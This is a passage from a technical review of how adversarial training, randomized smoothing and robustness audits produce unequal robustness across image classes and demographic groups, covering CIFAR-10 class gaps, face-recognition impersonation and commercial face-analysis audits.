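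Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂)/√(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

with the plus sign for the majority groups and the minus sign for the minority groups. Here τ sets the weight on the spurious feature.

The table gives the minority's clean accuracy for three cases of this model, with standard deviations of 1. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, and the ℓ2 budget is √2 times as large, following Wang and colleagues' scaling. (Their printed equation for the second classifier has τ in two places where the derivation has the new classifier's own coefficient, so these figures come from maximising accuracy directly.)

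| μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | ζ | Clean training | After ℓ2 perturbation | After ℓ∞ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 28.0% | 17.0% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 79.8% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 94.1% | 93.9% | 94.4% |

These cases match the regimes that Wang and colleagues describe. When the spurious feature is easier to read than the core one and the correlation is strong, both kinds of perturbation hurt the minority group. ℓ∞ perturbations can help that group when the correlation is moderate, or when the correlation is strong but the core feature is easier to read.

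An ℓ∞ perturbation reduces each feature's association with the label by the same amount, so the weaker association loses a larger share. In the second row, the spurious feature averages 0.4 among examples labelled +1, because it has the wrong sign in 40% of them. Subtracting 0.1 removes a quarter of that average but a tenth of the core feature's. In the first row, the spurious feature averages 1.8, so the core feature loses the larger share. An ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to the classifier's weights, so it mainly changes the feature with the larger weight, which is the core feature in all three rows.

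The gains in the table are under one point, while the loss in the first row is more than ten points. Wang and colleagues used a much smaller budget of 0.01, a hundredth of a standard deviation, which would lower the minority's accuracy in the first row by about one point. They checked the theory on synthetic data with two coordinates and linear classifiers, and got similar patterns from the proxy and from adversarial training with a new perturbation at every step. They did not test real images, where separability is hard to measure.

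Both papers find that ℓ2 training tends to increase reliance on the spurious feature, and that ℓ∞ training can do so when that feature is stronger than the core one. They differ on whether ℓ∞ training can also reduce this reliance, mainly because their models start from different assumptions. Wang and colleagues' model, in which the core feature is noisy, is probably closer to real photographs of birds. This noise is one possible explanation for the wider networks that relied less on backgrounds.

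They also mean different things by a "strong" feature. Doubling a feature's mean and standard deviation leaves its separability unchanged but halves the effect of a fixed perturbation budget. In Wang and colleagues' calculations, separability and scale coincide because every standard deviation is 1. In real images, a feature that separates the classes well could still be easy to perturb.

Everything above concerns perturbations tailored to each example. Perturbations shared by all examples from one source, or domain, may act differently. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that training with shared perturbations can remove features that vary between domains. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) proves, for a simple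 model, that they keep reliance on a spurious feature from growing as that feature's correlation with the label strengthens.

### From clean accuracy to robust accuracy

The results on minority groups so far are about clean accuracy. A group's robust error also includes its boundary error, so measuring it requires attacking every image in the group and averaging the results. In the linear model, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 at test time, ℓ∞ training lowers the minority's robust accuracy from 23.4% to 13.9% in the first row of the table, but raises it from 76.6% to 77.5% in the second and from 92.4% to 92.8% in the third. Clean accuracy moves in the same direction as robust accuracy in all three rows.

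Neural networks need not behave this way, because ordinary training can leave them with almost no robust accuracy to lose. Chiu and Ma measured the worst group directly. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA, with and without ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255. (What they call "robust accuracy" is the worst group's clean accuracy.)

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
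|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, clean | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| Waterbirds, under attack | 2.2% | 55.5% |
| CelebA, clean | 70.5% | 73.0% |
| CelebA, under attack | 1.6% | 37.7% |

The small rises in clean accuracy could be noise. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds test set have 642 images each, so the standard error of each clean Waterbirds figure is at most about 1.7 points. For CelebA it is about 3.3 points if the worst group is blond men, because the test set has only 180 of them. Still, Chiu and Ma found no sign of the harm seen in Moayeri and colleagues' frozen networks.

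The improvement under attack is far too large to be noise. An ordinary network misclassifies almost every image in its worst group under attack, so adversarial training can greatly raise a minority group's robust accuracy even if it also makes a network rely more on backgrounds.

On CelebA, the adversarially trained network had an average accuracy of 96.0% without an attack and 95.1% under attack, a drop of less than one point. Its worst group had an accuracy of 37.7% under attack, 57 points below the average. The lowest clean accuracy of any group was 73.0%, so this group lost at least 35 points. Neither the average nor the clean accuracies would have revealed a loss of that size.

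Chiu and Ma's averages need some caution, however. For the adversarially trained Waterbirds network, they report 38.3% accuracy under attack on average and 55.5% on the worst group. An average can't be lower than the worst group's accuracy, so the two figures cannot come from the same evaluation, and the Waterbirds gap remains unknown. The CelebA figures don't contradict each other in this way, but they come from the same set of experiments and need an independent check, preferably with a stronger attack and results for all four groups.

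## Controlled training experiments on image classes

To test how adversarial training affects the accuracy gap between classes, researchers can use a dataset with equal numbers of images per class. They train two networks of the same design on the same images, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially, and compare their accuracy on each class. Any change in the gap must then come from the training method.

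### Ordinary and adversarial training on the same images

Xu and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 and attacked both networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table shows the two classes with the highest clean error after ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

| Class | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, adversarial | Robust error, ordinary | Robust error, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
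| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |

Xu and colleagues give slightly different figures for cats in their text, 32.8% clean error and 82.4% robust error. The calculations below use the figures from the table.

Adversarial training made every class more robust and less accurate on clean images, but the trade-off varied widely between classes. For cats, clean accuracy fell by 23.5 points and robust accuracy rose by 17.3, while for automobiles, clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points and robust accuracy rose by 65.7.

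The other six classes fit the same pattern. Across all ten, the ranking by clean error after ordinary training closely matches the ranking by robust error after adversarial training, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The main exception is deer. Their clean error after ordinary training was 6.1%, close to the average of 5.8%, but their robust error after adversarial training was 74.7%, higher than for any class except cats.

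The robust errors also form two clusters, from 34% to 52% for six classes and from 66% to 83% for dogs, birds, deer and cats. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also describes a two-peaked distribution in class-wise robust accuracy and leaves its cause to future work.

Adversarial training lowers average clean accuracy, and Xu and colleagues ask whether this alone explains the wider gap between classes. They answer with their Gaussian model, but the measurements also allow a direct check. If adversarial training multiplied every class's clean error by the same factor, the standard deviation between classes would grow by that factor too, and its ratio to the average error would stay the same.

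The next table shows this comparison for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that Xu and colleagues also used. The CIFAR-100 figures come from Ahn's *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, which studies a small ResNet-9 network. Each cell gives the value after ordinary training, then after adversarial training.

| Dataset | Average clean error | Standard deviation between classes | Ratio |
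|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.8%, 16.2% | 2.8, 9.2 points | 0.48, 0.57 |
| SVHN | 4.4%, 11.7% | 1.1, 4.1 points | 0.25, 0.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.6%, 50.4% | 12.7, 21.6 points | 0.42, 0.43 |

Multiplying every class's error by the same factor would account for about three quarters of the increase in standard deviation on CIFAR-10, three fifths on SVHN and nine tenths on CIFAR-100. The rest comes from error on the hard classes rising by more than that factor. (The normalised standard deviation in Zhao and colleagues' figures more than tripled because it divides by average accuracy, which changes much less than average error.) A proportional increase still matters to anyone who depends on the weak class, since tripling an error of 11% adds 22 percentage points, while tripling an error of 2% adds 4.

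Xu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a wider network, WRN28. Robust error fell by about 5 points for both cats and automobiles, so the gap between them stayed at 48 points. On SVHN, the digits 3 and 8 had the highest clean errors after ordinary training and the highest robust errors after adversarial training (63.4% and 73.7%, compared with 38.8% for the digit 1).

Classifiers defended with randomized smoothing were also less robust on cats and dogs than on automobiles and ships, so the pattern doesn't depend on training with PGD. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a vote, and certifies the prediction as robust when the vote is clear enough.

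### The same classes are weak in different networks

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, wrote down their experimental plan before collecting the results, which makes selective reporting less likely. They measured how far each class's accuracy was above or below a network's average and compared these patterns between networks using cosine similarity. A value of 1 means two patterns have the same shape, and 0 means they are unrelated.

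For ordinarily trained networks of different designs, the similarity was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, above 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. It was lowest on MNIST, at 0.64 between two small networks, because accuracy on MNIST is so high that a few images can change the pattern. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference, with similarities above 0.97. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks resembled one another more than the ordinary ones, with similarities above 0.92.

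The gap was present even without adversarial training. An ordinarily trained ResNet56 had an average clean accuracy of 92.9% on CIFAR-10, and its worst class was about 9 points lower. After adversarial training, the average was 78.9% and the worst class was about 30 points lower. Average error rose from about 7% to 21% and worst-class error from about 16% to 51%, so both roughly tripled, much as in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

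The size of the gap varies with the dataset. In Tian and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the largest differences in robust accuracy between classes were 40 to 50 points on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another ten-class image set. On ImageNet, the difference reached 80 points among 12 randomly chosen classes.

Benz and colleagues suspect that a class is weak when another class looks like it. Their networks mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 families, such as people and reptiles, and the networks often mistook one kind of person for another but almost never for a reptile. In Ahn's adversarially trained networks, "people" and "small mammals" were among the families with an average robust accuracy below 13%, while the families for flowers and for fruit and vegetables were above 19%.

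### Larger training budgets

Adversarial training varies with the maximum size of the training perturbations, which the researcher chooses. Ma and colleagues tested ResNet50 networks with FGSM at 16/255, and their findings show how the results for different classes changed with that maximum.

| Training budget | Average | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 28.9% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
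| 8/255 | 37.7% | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% |
| 12/255 | 39.4% | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| 16/255 | 41.3% | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% |

This isn't a floor effect, because the average was already 28.9% at the smallest budget, and cats and deer lost accuracy as the budget rose. The spread also grew relative to the average, with the normalised standard deviation rising from 0.39 to 0.48.

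The weakness of the FGSM attack is a more serious problem. Under 20-step PGD with the same test budget, average robust accuracy was only 3.3% at the smallest training budget and 23.9% at the largest. FGSM therefore missed adversarial examples for most of the images that seemed robust at the smallest training budget. If cats were also below average under PGD, their robust accuracy at that training budget was below 3.3%, rather than the 12.0% measured with FGSM. Their apparent decline from 12.0% to 7.8% could disappear or even reverse under a stronger attack.

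Wei and colleagues provide better evidence of harm to hard classes. They found that, around the most robust epochs, training with budgets above 8/255 made birds, cats and deer less robust. They measured this with a PGD test on which the networks score well above zero. These three classes also had the highest robust errors in Xu and colleagues' network.

Wei and colleagues saw a related pattern in TRADES when they raised β, the weight on its robustness penalty, from 1 to 8. The easy classes became more robust and lost little clean accuracy, while birds, cats and deer gained little robustness and lost much more clean accuracy.

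These comparisons average each class's accuracy over 20 epochs, which smooths out swings of nearly 10 points in worst-class accuracy from one epoch to the next. The 4.2-point drop for cats in Ma and colleagues' table is smaller than many of these swings, but accuracy fell steadily across the four networks, so chance is a less likely explanation.

The swings may partly reflect some classes gaining accuracy while others lose it. Between epochs 108 and 110 of the run described earlier, worst-class accuracy rose by 4.6 points while average accuracy fell by 0.6 points. If the same class was worst both times, the other nine must have lost about 1.2 points on average.

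The harm to hard classes disappeared later in training, when larger budgets reduced robust overfitting. Robust overfitting occurs when robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on new ones.

Some classes seem to gain almost nothing at any budget. Ahn trained CIFAR-100 networks with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Even at the largest budget, clean accuracy on chairs stayed close to an ordinary network's. Clean accuracy on foxes fell below 20% with PGD training, and robust accuracy on foxes stayed below 5% throughout. Each class has only 100 test images, so small differences between budgets mean little, but the contrast between chairs and foxes is much too large to be noise.

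### Changing the other classes

All these experiments keep the same set of classes, so they can't show whether cat images are hard to classify in themselves or hard to distinguish from the other classes. In their *DAFA* paper, Lee and colleagues tested this by using TRADES to train one network on cats, dogs, horses, deer and birds, and another on cats, airplanes, ships, trucks and automobiles. The cat images were the same in both.

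Among the animals, cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes. Among the vehicles, they had the highest.

This rules out explanations that depend only on the cat images, such as poor photographs or an unusual variety of poses, because those would have lowered robust accuracy for cats in both tasks. The result also fits the full ten-class task, where the network labelled attacked cats mostly as similar classes such as dogs.

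The first experiment replaced all four alternatives at once, so Lee and colleagues also paired birds with deer, horses and trucks separately. They chose these three classes because they were about equally easy for networks to classify when paired with one another, but differed in how closely they resemble birds. After both ordinary and adversarial training, accuracy on birds was higher when the other class was less similar to birds. The accuracy gap between the two classes was also smaller, and adversarial training widened it less.

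Lee and colleagues then looked for the same relationship across all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They measured the distance between classes in the network's last internal layer, where similar-looking images should produce similar values. Classes with a smaller average distance to the others had lower robust accuracy, but the spread of images within a class had no clear relationship with robust accuracy. This counts against using spread to represent difficulty, as several of the Gaussian theorems do.

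The distance measurements are weaker evidence than the substitution experiments because they come from the same network whose accuracy they are meant to explain. A network that has failed to separate cats from dogs will place them close together. With only ten classes, a correlation can also depend heavily on two or three of them.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained networks to tell birds from cats and gave one class a larger training budget. This improved accuracy on that class. The result is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger budget for every class can harm accuracy on cats. Raising only the cats' budget pushes the decision boundary towards neighbouring classes, but raising every class's budget also pushes it in the opposite direction.

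### More data and newer models

Most of the experiments so far use small networks and the standard training images. The strongest models on public leaderboards often train on many more images, including some from image generators. The extra data might help a network separate similar classes.

Shah and colleagues' certified scores for 17 leaderboard models suggest that training with extra or generated images helps but does not stop some classes from being weaker than others. Five of the models are labelled as trained this way, and cat was the weakest class in all five. In the other twelve, the weakest class was either cat or dog.

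Two models by the same developers, apparently of the same design, allow a nearly controlled comparison of training with and without extra data. With the extra data, the score rose from 0.242 to 0.335 for cats and from 0.628 to 0.654 for automobiles. The gap between the best and worst classes narrowed from 0.385 to 0.319.

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to have larger differences between classes, but this depends on the measure. The absolute differences in score were larger because the scores were higher. Relative to the average score, the differences were smaller in the most robust models. The five models with the highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard had an average Gini coefficient of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the five with the lowest. All of these scores depend on how confident a model's outputs are, so comparing accuracies under attack could give a different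 result.

The scored models also date mostly from 2019 to 2021. Results for newer vision-language models, which match images to written descriptions and can classify images without training on a fixed list of labels, often aren't broken down by class. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives one zero-shot robust accuracy figure for each of 13 image datasets. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) tests robustness on 1,000 random images from each dataset. Stanford Cars has 196 classes, so this is about five images per class, which is enough for an average but not for a reliable worst-class figure.

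There is also reason to expect gaps in vision-language models. Lee and colleagues' substitutions suggest that which classes are weak depends on the other classes available, and a user of a vision-language model can choose those freely. The same model might therefore be robust on cats with one list of labels and vulnerable with another. One could test this without retraining by attacking the same class under two lists of labels.

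### Created, amplified or revealed

Xu and colleagues write that adversarial training can cause a strong disparity between classes which is "originally negligible in natural training", while Lee and colleagues write that it amplifies a disparity which ordinary training already produces. A third possibility is that an ordinary network already has smaller margins on some classes, but a standard attack hides this by defeating every class completely. Adversarial training would then only reveal the difference, by raising accuracy under attack.

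In Xu and colleagues' table, robust error after adversarial training differed by 48.4 points between cats and automobiles. Splitting this gap into parts helps to test these interpretations.

| Part of the gap | Size |
|---|---|
| Difference in clean error already present after ordinary training | 9.5 points |
| Difference in clean error added by adversarial training | 19.2 points |
| Difference in boundary error after adversarial training | 19.7 points |

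The first row suggests that adversarial training doesn't create the gap from nothing. An ordinary network already misclassified cats six times as often as automobiles, a difference of almost nine standard errors, so it isn't sampling noise. Benz and colleagues likewise found similar patterns across classes in an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet50 on ImageNet. However, adversarial training can itself harm a class. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a larger training budget made cats less robust on the same images, so the loss came from how the network was trained.

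The second row is evidence against the idea that adversarial training only reveals existing margins. Those 19.2 points come from unaltered cat images that the network misclassifies, and existing margins can't explain why it starts to get them wrong.

Hidden margins could explain much of the result in the third row. Benz and colleagues attacked a ResNet56 that had probably been trained in the ordinary way, since its clean accuracy was 93.7%. The attack was mild, leaving average accuracy at 59.5%, and cats were the most vulnerable class. Dogs were the most vulnerable under several natural disturbances, including frost and pixelation, so the weakness of cats under attack was not just a general sensitivity to altered images.

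Small margins would also help explain the results for deer. After ordinary training, deer had a lower clean error than dogs (6.1% against 10.0%), but after adversarial training they had a higher robust error (74.7% against 66.4%). The same reversal appeared in the wider network. If deer have small margins in an ordinary network, their clean accuracy would not show it.

Amplification accounts for more of the evidence than the other two explanations. It fits the close match between the two rankings, the roughly proportional growth in clean error, and the bird experiments, where adversarial training widened the gap less when the other class looked less like a bird. Ahn reaches a similar conclusion from CIFAR-100, where the classes that networks learned unsteadily from clean images also gained least from adversarial training.

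Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied individual images in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and their results suggest a possible mechanism. They compared the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images in networks trained with budgets from 0 to 8/255. The distance between a network's output probabilities and the correct answer stayed small for the easy images at every budget, but rose sharply with the budget for the hard ones.

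Attacks do the most harm to images with small margins. The network can fit these images during training by memorising their labels, but this doesn't help it classify new images. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard training images and fall on test images. Accuracy on the easy training images hardly changed. Removing the hard images from the later part of training improved test accuracy under both methods, with a larger gain under adversarial training.

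This mechanism can explain the gap between classes only if hard images are more common in the weak classes. That is likely for cats, given their high clean error, but much less obvious for deer.

Researchers could test the explanations more directly by attacking an ordinary network with very small perturbations and recording how many images of each class it still classifies correctly at each perturbation size. They could then train the same design adversarially on the same images and repeat the measurements. If deer already had unusually small margins in the ordinary network, part of their weakness would have existed before adversarial training. If their margins were typical, adversarial training would have produced the weakness.

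## Audits of trained models by class and demographic group

An audit measures how the robustness of already trained models differs between groups. Nanda and colleagues audited ordinarily trained image classifiers. They estimated each image's margin, which avoided the floor effect and let them compare groups at every perturbation size.

### Comparing margins

Nanda and colleagues say that a classifier has "robustness bias" if the members of some group lie significantly closer to the decision boundary than everyone else, or significantly farther from it. They plot a curve for each group g:

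I_g(τ) = share of group g that the model classifies correctly with a margin above τ

At τ = 0 the curve gives the group's clean accuracy, and at τ = ε its robust accuracy for a budget of ε. The area under the curve is the group's average margin, if misclassified images count as zero. Their bias score is the relative difference between this area and the average area for the other groups. A group with an average margin of 0.3 has a score of −0.25 if the average elsewhere is 0.4. (The printed formula adds up the other groups' curves, but the score only makes sense with their mean, which is what a figure caption calls the same sum.)

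The curve counts the whole group, but the paper's formal definition of equal robustness compares only the images that the model classifies correctly, so the two can rank groups differently. Suppose a model classifies 60% of group A and 95% of group B correctly, and the margin is above τ for half of A's correct images and 40% of B's. Among correctly classified images, A is more robust, by 50% to 40%, and this comparison isolates the margins. Among all images, B has the higher group robust accuracy, by 38% to 30%. An auditor who reports only the first comparison could make a group look more robust by using a model that misclassifies its difficult images even without an attack.

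### How often the estimates agree

The audit covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 20 families of CIFAR-100 classes, and two sets of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. Of the 151 groups compared, 130 were CIFAR classes or families and 13 were age groups that the face models predict. Only about eight were defined by sex or race, so the overall agreement rates mostly reflect results for objects and animals.

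Because exact margins are too hard to compute for a deep network, Nanda and colleagues estimated them with two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. The size of a successful perturbation is an upper bound on the margin, and they used randomized smoothing to get a lower bound. To test these estimates, they trained a logistic regression, whose exact margins can be calculated with a formula, and checked whether each method gave the bias score the right sign. They then compared the two attacks on five common networks: AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and SqueezeNet.

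| Comparison | Same sign | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack and exact distances | 125 of 151 | 83% |
| Smoothing and exact distances | 101 of 151 | 67% |
| DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, five networks | 708 of 755 | 94% |

The attacks' 94% agreement is well above the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, but it doesn't show that either attack is accurate, because both could miss the same nearby boundary. The exact test used a linear model, whose boundaries are much simpler than a deep network's. The sign of a group's bias also doesn't indicate its size, and the sign can easily flip when the bias is close to zero.

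On the deep networks, smoothing and the attacks agreed in 73% to 83% of comparisons on the face datasets, but in only 54% on CIFAR-100. Nanda and colleagues warn against reading much into these figures, because smoothing changes the classifier before measuring its robustness.

### Randomized smoothing changes class accuracy

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's prediction with a vote over many copies of the image, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a probability p above one half, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For example, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a certified radius of 0.64. The procedure estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

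Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the noise itself biases the smoothed classifier towards some classes. Suppose a network assigns one class to the inside of a ball of radius R and another to everything outside. In d dimensions, a noise vector has a typical length of about σ√d. Once this exceeds R, most noisy copies of even the ball's centre fall outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the inner class. For a ball of radius 1, this happens at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions but at only 0.14 in fifty.

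CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14, while the usual ℓ2 attack budget is 0.5. Real decision regions are not balls, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that some unbounded regions, such as narrow cones, also shrink.

In their experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise had clean accuracy ranging from 78% to 96% across classes. After smoothing with σ = 0.12, the range was 0% to 100%. With σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten classes had 0% accuracy.

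In practice, researchers train the network on noisy images before smoothing it. This helps, but the gap between classes still grows as they add noise, until even the best class becomes inaccurate. The accuracies below were measured without an attack.

| Noise σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean certified radius, all images | Mean certified radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
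| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Measuring robustness only on correctly classified images can be misleading. In the last column, robustness by that measure rises fivefold while the accuracy of the worst class falls to almost zero.

Increasing the number of noisy copies of each training image does not reliably raise accuracy on the worst class. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, going from one copy to ten raised that accuracy from 55% to 68%, but fifty copies lowered it to 48%. Mohapatra and colleagues recommend limiting σ and adapting the training noise to the shape of the data.

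A difference in certified radius between groups may come from the network, the noise added in smoothing, or both. To tell which, an auditor needs each group's accuracy before and after smoothing.

### Race, age and sex in face models

On UTKFace, where the task was to predict one of five age groups, Nanda and colleagues found that images labelled black were less robust than average in every network, and images labelled Asian were more robust. Among the age groups, 40–60 was consistently less robust and 0–15 consistently more robust. Results for ages 15–25 and over 60 depended on the network. On Adience, the difference between men and women was small.

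*Linking convolutional kernel size to generalization bias in face analysis CNNs* (2023) supports the result for race on UTKFace and on a second dataset, FairFace. The paper varied the size of the image patches that a network's first layer processes. At every patch size tested, the perturbations that fooled the network were significantly smaller for the Black group than for any other group.

The other audits in this section are of classifiers, but *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) studies networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from it. The attack searches for a perturbation, within an ℓ∞ limit, that moves the code as far as possible. The study measured how much the rebuilt image changed, using 60 CelebA images from each of four groups: young men, old men,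 young women and old women.

Old women's images changed most, and old women are the smallest of the four groups in CelebA. Group size doesn't explain the whole pattern, because men were more robust than women although CelebA has fewer men. The penalty β controls how strongly training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution. Raising β from 1 to 5 made all four groups more robust, though old women remained the least robust. Raising it to 10 undid most of the improvement.

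Some attacked images of old women came out looking like young women. To measure this, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues gave the rebuilt images to classifiers that predict sex and age. They conclude that old women suffered the greatest loss of accuracy on age. The drops between the clean and attacked versions, calculated from their tables, are less consistent:

| Group | Sex, β = 1 | Sex, β = 5 | Age, β = 1 | Age, β = 5 |
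|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 31.7 points | 11.7 | 21.7 | −3.3 (a gain) |
| Old men | 20.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Young women | 25.0 | 3.3 | 28.3 | 3.3 |
| Old women | 28.3 | 11.7 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

Old women lost the most accuracy in only one of the four columns. They had the lowest accuracy on sex after the attack at both settings, but they also had the lowest before it. With 60 images per group, one image changes accuracy by 1.7 points and the standard errors are around 5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The attack targets the autoencoder rather than the sex and age classifiers, so the table doesn't show those classifiers' robust accuracy.

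### Evading recognition and being impersonated

In face recognition, each class is a person, so low accuracy on a class is a risk to an individual. In *Sy-FAR*, Najjar, Ronen and Sharif (2025) tested networks that recognise ten celebrities, five men and five women. Their attack changes only the pixels inside a pair of eyeglass frames added to the photograph, since a real attacker could print and wear such frames. Even after adversarial training against patches that cover part of the face, the networks' robust accuracy was much lower for some people than for others. Antonio Banderas and Beyoncé were among the most vulnerable. With only about 30 test photographs per person, a robust accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

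Najjar and colleagues also measured which people the network wrongly named. In their example, the network chooses between two people, and under attack it correctly identifies the first in 80% of their photographs and the second in 40%. It therefore mistakes the second person for the first in 60% of the second person's photographs, but makes the opposite mistake in only 20% of the first person's. The first person has twice the robust accuracy but is three times as easy to impersonate. Group robust accuracy does not measure this risk because it counts errors by the person in the photograph. In networks already trained to reduce differences between classes, a disproportionate share of the wrong answers named Hugh Grant, Colin Powell and Will Smith.

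*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also found men easier to impersonate. Using ten public figures, it altered a photograph of one so that a model would name another. Attacks that tried to pass a man off as a woman succeeded least often, at 23%. By race, attacks succeeded 62% of the time between white figures and between South Asian figures, but at most 29% when the source or the target was Black. Each racial group had only two or three people, which the paper says is too few to draw conclusions.

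Still, other work on face recognition has found similar results. *FairDeFace* (2025) tested methods that alter photographs to stop face recognition from identifying people. Most of these methods succeeded least often on Black men, whom face recognition identified well. Najjar and colleagues also cite earlier research in which small perturbations protected minority groups' privacy less well.

The direction of the gap may therefore depend on the task. Black faces were easier to attack in the age classifiers but seem harder to disguise from recognition systems. Whether a group benefits from robustness depends on who alters the image, because a model that resists perturbations protects people against impersonation but also makes it harder for them to avoid surveillance.

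### Chest X-rays

Recent studies of chest X-ray models mostly examine patient groups and attacks separately. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares six models across patient groups, but uses "robustness" to mean resistance to shortcuts, such as treating a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compares performance by sex, age and race on unaltered images.

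*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to make realistic changes that mislead a classifier. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in a two-way task, but for only 73.8% when there were several possible diseases. In the second task, some of the model's new answers may therefore be reasonable readings of the altered image. An audit by patient group would need to check whether clinicians' readings stay the same in every group, because a change that leaves the diagnosis clear in one group might obscure it in another.

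The data for such an audit already exist. The 2026 subgroup study uses a test set of 33,394 images, so a group that makes up 5% of it would have about 1,700 images, and the standard error of its accuracy would be at most 1.2 percentage points. The study also resamples the test set so that disease is equally common in every group. An audit of robustness would need to do the same if healthy and diseased images have different margins.

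### Auditing systems from the outside

Outsiders can usually see only a commercial system's outputs. *Two-Face* (2021) added fixed kinds of noise to photographs and sent them to services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. On the original photographs, gender-detection accuracy differed by at most 3 percentage points between groups defined by gender and ethnicity. One kind of colour noise widened the largest gap for Microsoft to 36.25 points. A second kind of noise barely changed overall accuracy but widened the gap to as much as 17.5 points for Face++. For age prediction, noise narrowed the gap for Face++ by almost 11 points.

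Fixed noise does not look for the worst perturbation for each photograph, so the true robustness gaps could be larger or smaller.

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use the system's confidence instead of an attack. For each image they compute

g = √(π/2) · max(0, p_correct − p_other)

where p_correct is the model's output for the correct class and p_other is its highest output for any other class. The GREAT Score is the average of g, so it lies between 0 and about 1.25.

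Li and colleagues scored the robustness of six commercial gender classifiers on artificial faces, using 500 per group. All six scored lower on young faces than on old ones, with the widest gap for BetaFace (0.662 against 0.950) and the narrowest for Baidu (1.029 against 1.097). All six also scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. To check the scores, Li and colleagues attacked one of the services, DeepFace, using up to 100 queries per image. Its accuracy under attack was also lower for the lower-scoring groups, at 72.6% for young faces against 84.4% for old ones, and 65.8% with glasses against 89.0% without.

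A generator produced the faces, and another classifier supplied the gender labels that were treated as correct. If that classifier makes more mistakes on young faces, the commercial services will appear less robust on those faces.

Errors in group labels can distort the measured gap between groups. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (2025) shows that more reliable labels give less biased estimates of fairness. Suppose two equally large groups have robust accuracies of 60% and 40%, and an automatic labeller puts a random 10% of each in the wrong group. The audit will find 58% and 42%, so the gap will appear to be 16 points instead of 20.

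### GF-Score and the size of the gap

Shah and colleagues published the GF-Score in April 2026. They compute its class scores by averaging g within each class. Cat was the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models. Across their 22 public models, they report a clear positive correlation between the overall score and the gap between the best and worst class scores, which they interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness.

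The paper doesn't give a correlation coefficient, but its results for the 17 CIFAR-10 models are enough to calculate one. The table shows correlations with 95% intervals, using both the GREAT Score and the leaderboard's robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| | With GREAT Score | With robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Range between classes | 0.87 (0.68 to 0.95) | 0.55 (0.09 to 0.81) |
| Gini coefficient | −0.80 (−0.93 to −0.52) | −0.64 (−0.86 to −0.23) |

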